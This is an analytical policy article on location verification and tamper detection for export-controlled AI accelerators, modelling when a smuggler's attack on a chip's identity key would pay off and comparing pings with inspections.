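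The FlexHEG design needs regular upkeep of another kind. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the second processor could block the chip unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. This would counter smugglers who refuse updates to keep a known flaw open. But at that interval someone would have to issue 24 updates over a six-year service life, and if the updates stopped, every honest owner's accelerators would be blocked too. The interval is adjustable, so whoever issues the updates could lengthen it before stopping.

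Detecting tampering with radio waves might make repairs easier. In 2022, Staat and colleagues monitored the radio signal between two antennas inside a server and could detect a needle less than a millimeter thick entering the case. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) lists among the method's advantages that it can be retrofitted to existing machines and started afresh. A technician could therefore open the case, replace a part and record a new baseline. The owner must not be able to do this alone, or they could tamper with the server and record the result as normal.

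### When wear looks like tampering

Corrosion in a mesh can produce the same signal as drilling, and wear can make a genuine chip fail a test meant to catch fakes. Genuine Hopper GPUs have already failed ordinary attestation because Nvidia had turned off a faulty memory channel to repair them. Nvidia makes this repair during diagnostics, before a faulty unit is returned for replacement. Five releases of the r550 driver series reported a mismatch on repaired GPUs, and Nvidia told users to upgrade to r550.127.05 or later, which recognizes the change.

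Nvidia could solve this with a driver update because it designed the repair and knew which measurements would change. Gradual wear is less predictable. A disabled memory channel might also alter the race in Tee and Happel's program, and nobody would know the right new fingerprint without running the program on the repaired chip. Someone trustworthy would have to watch, since an owner could otherwise report a repair and register a different GPU in its place. Keeping repaired chips in service would avoid scrapping good hardware, but each repair would need an inspector's visit or a trip back to the manufacturer.

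## When an attack becomes worth its cost

A location check can deter smugglers without being unbreakable, as long as defeating it costs more than they would gain. This has to stay true in every year that the accelerator is in use. Both amounts fall with time, because attacks get cheaper and an accelerator earns less as it ages. A check that deters smugglers at first sale can stop deterring them later if the cost of the attack falls faster than the gain.

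### The break-even condition

An attack pays when

F/N + c < V,

where F is the cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips it serves, c is the cost of repeating it on each chip, and V is the gain per chip.

As an illustration, suppose that at first sale F is $10 million, N is 1,000, c is $2,000 and V is $10,000. The attack then costs $12,000 a chip, $2,000 more than it gains. Suppose also that F and c halve every two years, a fall of about 29% a year. The table compares the cost with the gain at two rates of decline.

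| Years since first sale | Attack cost per chip | Gain if V falls 30% a year | Gain if V falls 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $8,485 | $7,000 | $8,500 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $4,900 | $7,225 |
| 3 | $4,243 | $3,430 | $6,141 |
| 4 | $3,000 | $2,401 | $5,220 |
| 5 | $2,121 | $1,681 | $4,437 |

If V falls 30% a year, the attack never becomes profitable, even after the five years, because the gain falls slightly faster than the cost. If V falls 15% a year, the attack becomes profitable after about one year, but the profit is then only $15 a chip, or $15,000 in total on an outlay of $8.5 million, so nobody would attempt it. By the third year the profit is about $1,900 a chip on an outlay of $4,243, a 45% return.

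The development project might also fail. If only half of such projects succeed, an attacker should expect to spend 2F per success, and the cost at first sale rises to $22,000 a chip. With V falling 15% a year, the attack would then take a little over four years to break even.

The same arithmetic shows how much margin a design needs at the start. If attack costs fall by a share a each year and the gain falls by a smaller share v, an attack on a chip that has to last L years must cost at least

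V × ((1 − v)/(1 − a))^L

at first sale. With a at 29%, v at 15% and a six-year service life, that is about three times V, or $30,000 a chip.

### What a diverted accelerator is worth

Reported sales give a rough price for a smuggled accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS, an American nonprofit, traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million, about $30,000 each, to Chinese research institutions. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, at most $37,500 each, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

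The gain V is smaller than the resale price, because a smuggler has to buy the accelerator before selling it. If a middleman buys an accelerator for $25,000 and sells it for $30,000 to $37,500, the margin is $5,000 to $12,500, less shipping and bribes. The $10,000 in the example is therefore a reasonable guess for a middleman, but it could be much too low for a company that wants to train models and can't get the hardware any other way.

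The best evidence on how fast V falls is the price of renting older accelerators. Zeoli's figures show A100 rent falling about 18% a year since 2020. If V falls at that rate, the attack in the example becomes worth its cost after about 15 months. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a steeper rate, without a source, saying that the price of a given amount of chip computing power falls 30% a year. That rate describes what new chips offer for the money. An old chip should lose value about as quickly if buyers can get new ones freely, but Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

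Rent is also an imperfect guide, because someone who diverts an accelerator in its fourth year gets only the years it has left. If the rent falls 18% a year and the accelerator retires after six years, the rent still to come at year t is worth

V(t) = V × (0.82^t − 0.82^6)/(1 − 0.82^6).

The accelerator's remaining rent falls by 26% in the first year and by 40% in the fourth. On these assumptions the attack in the example never pays, but late in the second year its cost is only 13% above the gain, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in F. If the accelerator stays in use for nine years instead of six, its remaining rent falls more slowly and the attack pays after slightly less than two years. A longer service life gives attackers more time and makes each old chip more valuable to steal.

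| How V changes | When the $12,000 attack pays | Attack cost at first sale needed to last six years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 15% a year (illustrative) | After one year | $30,200 |
| Falls 18% a year, like A100 rents | After 15 months | $24,300 |
| Falls with the rent left in a six-year life | Never | $10,600 |
| Falls 30% a year (unsourced rate for new chips) | Never | $10,000 |

V can also rise. H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so a verifier that had assumed a steady decline would have overestimated its safety.

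Government policy also changes V, sometimes overnight. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States now allows sales of the H200 to China case by case, with a 25% tariff. If licenses were easy to get, a Chinese buyer would have little reason to pay a premium much larger than the tariff for a smuggled H200, or about $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. Blackwell chips have no such ceiling because Chinese companies can't legally buy them.

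Chinese companies can also rent accelerators that stay abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* cites this as an objection to tracking, since a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping cannot distinguish these cases. But cheap renting also makes smuggling less attractive, which reduces what a smuggler would pay to defeat the ping. In November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips over the cloud, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. If the limits work, they close one route to computing power and make copied identity keys more valuable.

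### When a smuggler needs no attack

A smuggler will pay for key extraction only if failing the check would cost more. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for overseas neoclouds that don't run Fleet Intelligence. A large neocloud would still worry about losing its supply of GPUs, but a shell company that exists for one shipment has no future supply to lose and can ignore the pings.

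Many smugglers already work this way. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia legally imports the GPUs, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay-based checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing, before anyone installs the chips.

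The cost of key extraction therefore matters only once the cheaper routes are closed. Closing them requires someone to set a deadline for every exported chip to reply and to investigate any that miss it. Until then, even a badly protected key might go years without being attacked, which would be little evidence that it is secure.

### How many chips share the development cost

N varies far more than the other inputs. Grunewald puts shipments at between a handful and 10,000 GPUs. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The table keeps F at $10 million and c at $2,000.

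| Chips that share the attack | Development cost per chip | Total cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $1,250,000 | $1,252,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 20,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 450,000 | $22 | $2,022 |

At first sale, the attack breaks even at F/(V − c), or 1,250 chips. A ring that handles a few crates a year could not afford the attack alone. One with 20,000 chips would profit from the first day, and would still profit with V falling 30% a year, since the cost would stay at about a quarter of the gain. The last row is an upper limit, because the 450,000 chips included several models and an attack on one may not work on another.

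Small rings can also share the cost of an attack. The developer could sell it as a service, as criminals already do with other hacking tools, so the relevant N would be the number of chips in the whole market.

Smugglers may also get an attack without having to develop it, if academic researchers publish one or an intelligence service hands one over. F then drops to almost zero, and the attack is profitable once c is less than V. In the first table, publication in the third year would cut the smuggler's cost from $4,243 a chip to about $700. The attack would immediately be profitable, even if V had fallen 30% a year to $3,430.

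At large scale, protection depends mainly on c, the cost of breaking each additional chip. A design that takes $50 million to break, but then just a laptop and ten minutes per chip, protects only against small rings. A design that takes $5 million to break but needs a week of laboratory work on each chip could hold off a large ring for longer. Firmware flaws are the worst case because an attacker can exploit them on each additional chip for almost nothing.

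Ruined chips add to c as well. If extraction destroys a share p of the accelerators and each costs P, the loss per success is

pP/(1 − p).

With p at 10% and P at $25,000, this comes to about $2,800, which is more than c in the example. This part of the cost would fall too, because attackers would ruin fewer accelerators with practice and old accelerators are worth less.

### How CSET compared pings with inspections

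The calculation depends on the government's limited budget for catching smugglers as well as the attacker's costs. In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation mechanisms were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They judged that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria, and that the others fell short on security.

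They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Tavenner reports that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET's *Export Controls* concludes in favor of a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the ping has "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

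CSET's ten million scenarios are runs of one model with different inputs, so they all share its assumptions. For an old chip, the most important assumption is whether key extraction gets easier with time, and CSET's headline result doesn't settle that. If the model held that difficulty constant, its result would be more reliable for new accelerators than for those in their sixth year.

A simple calculation shows how far the advantage could shrink. Suppose that pings find r times as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections when no smuggler has a copied key. If a share q of smuggled chips later has a working copy, pings find only the rest, and they remain the better value as long as

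q < 1 − 1/r.

Pings outperform inspections until 80% of smuggled chips have a copied key if r is 5, or until 50% do if r is 2. An inspector who tests the actual chip also detects copied keys. A verifier that follows CSET's advice should therefore expect to spend a larger share of its budget on inspections as a chip model ages.

Cost estimates for the pings vary. IAPS put a software-only system at under $1 million for several years, while Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer adds that a demonstration on H100s used rented Google servers, so a verifier might not need to build its own. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 smuggled accelerators at $30,000 each.

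Spending more on inspections won't be enough if owners can predict them. The Chip Security Act's committee text lists "periodic" on-site audits, and Rehman objects that periodic doesn't mean random. An owner who knows the date can bring the accelerators back, or borrow some, for the day.

### How strong the check has to be

Avellar argues that a mechanism people can evade is still valuable if it makes evasion more expensive. She wants measures that could work within about a year, and suggests pings as a first check, followed by a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. IAPS makes a similar case for software-only pings on today's chips. AI Frontiers cites James Petrie, who proposed the off-switch circuits, as saying that Nvidia's secret key is difficult to remove from the chip. The article also gives the main doubt about this approach, which is that the need for highly specialized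 tools may not deter a motivated attacker, given the stakes.

Researchers who consider governments as attackers call for much stronger protection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Baker and colleagues at RAND, who consider treaties between rival powers, write that features built into chips face "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges", such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust.

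The break-even condition explains much of this gap. A government could spread F over every chip its companies use, might value the computing power well above the market price, and wouldn't be put off by a $10 million project. F offers almost no protection against such an attacker, but it is prohibitive for a middleman with 500 chips. Software-only pings can therefore be useful against smugglers and still be inadequate for a treaty. It is less clear whether smuggling into China is closer to the middleman's case or the government's, because the buyers in C4ADS's cases reportedly included institutions with ties to the defense and intelligence sectors.

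Some proposals match the strength of the protection to the buyer. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would give manufacturers that secure their chips wider access to allied and neutral countries, but not to China or Russia, because those countries might get around the security. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) suggested that tamper-evident chips could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, with stronger protection in later generations of chips.

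Two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, object to the requirement itself. In July 2025 they asked House members for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before passing any law, according to Transformer. They warned that the measures could cost too much and still miss their goals. The association has since called the mandates untested, while CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls location verification "proven technology".

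The demonstration on H100s is good evidence that timing a signed reply from the chip works. But industry is right that no one has publicly tested whether the identity key would withstand an owner with a laboratory. Nvidia could address that objection by paying outside teams to attack its chips and publishing what the attacks cost.

Baker and colleagues also call for companies and governments to organize such attacks on proposed designs. The results would replace the guesses for F and c with measurements. However, a state laboratory might do better than a hired team, and the figures would need updating as equipment improved.

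The Chip Security Act sets no threshold of this kind. The committee text that Rehman quotes calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", which depends on what manufacturers can do, regardless of what smugglers would gain. The version offered for the defense bill comes closer because its assessments would include an estimate of the cost of an attack, but Commerce would still need to estimate V to know whether that cost was high enough.

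If the bill became law in December 2026, the last required assessment would be due around the end of 2031. An accelerator exported in early 2028 would then be nearly four years old, with two years left in a six-year service life. If its value fell 15% a year while attack costs kept halving every two years, the cost of an attack relative to the gain would drop by another 31% in those two years.
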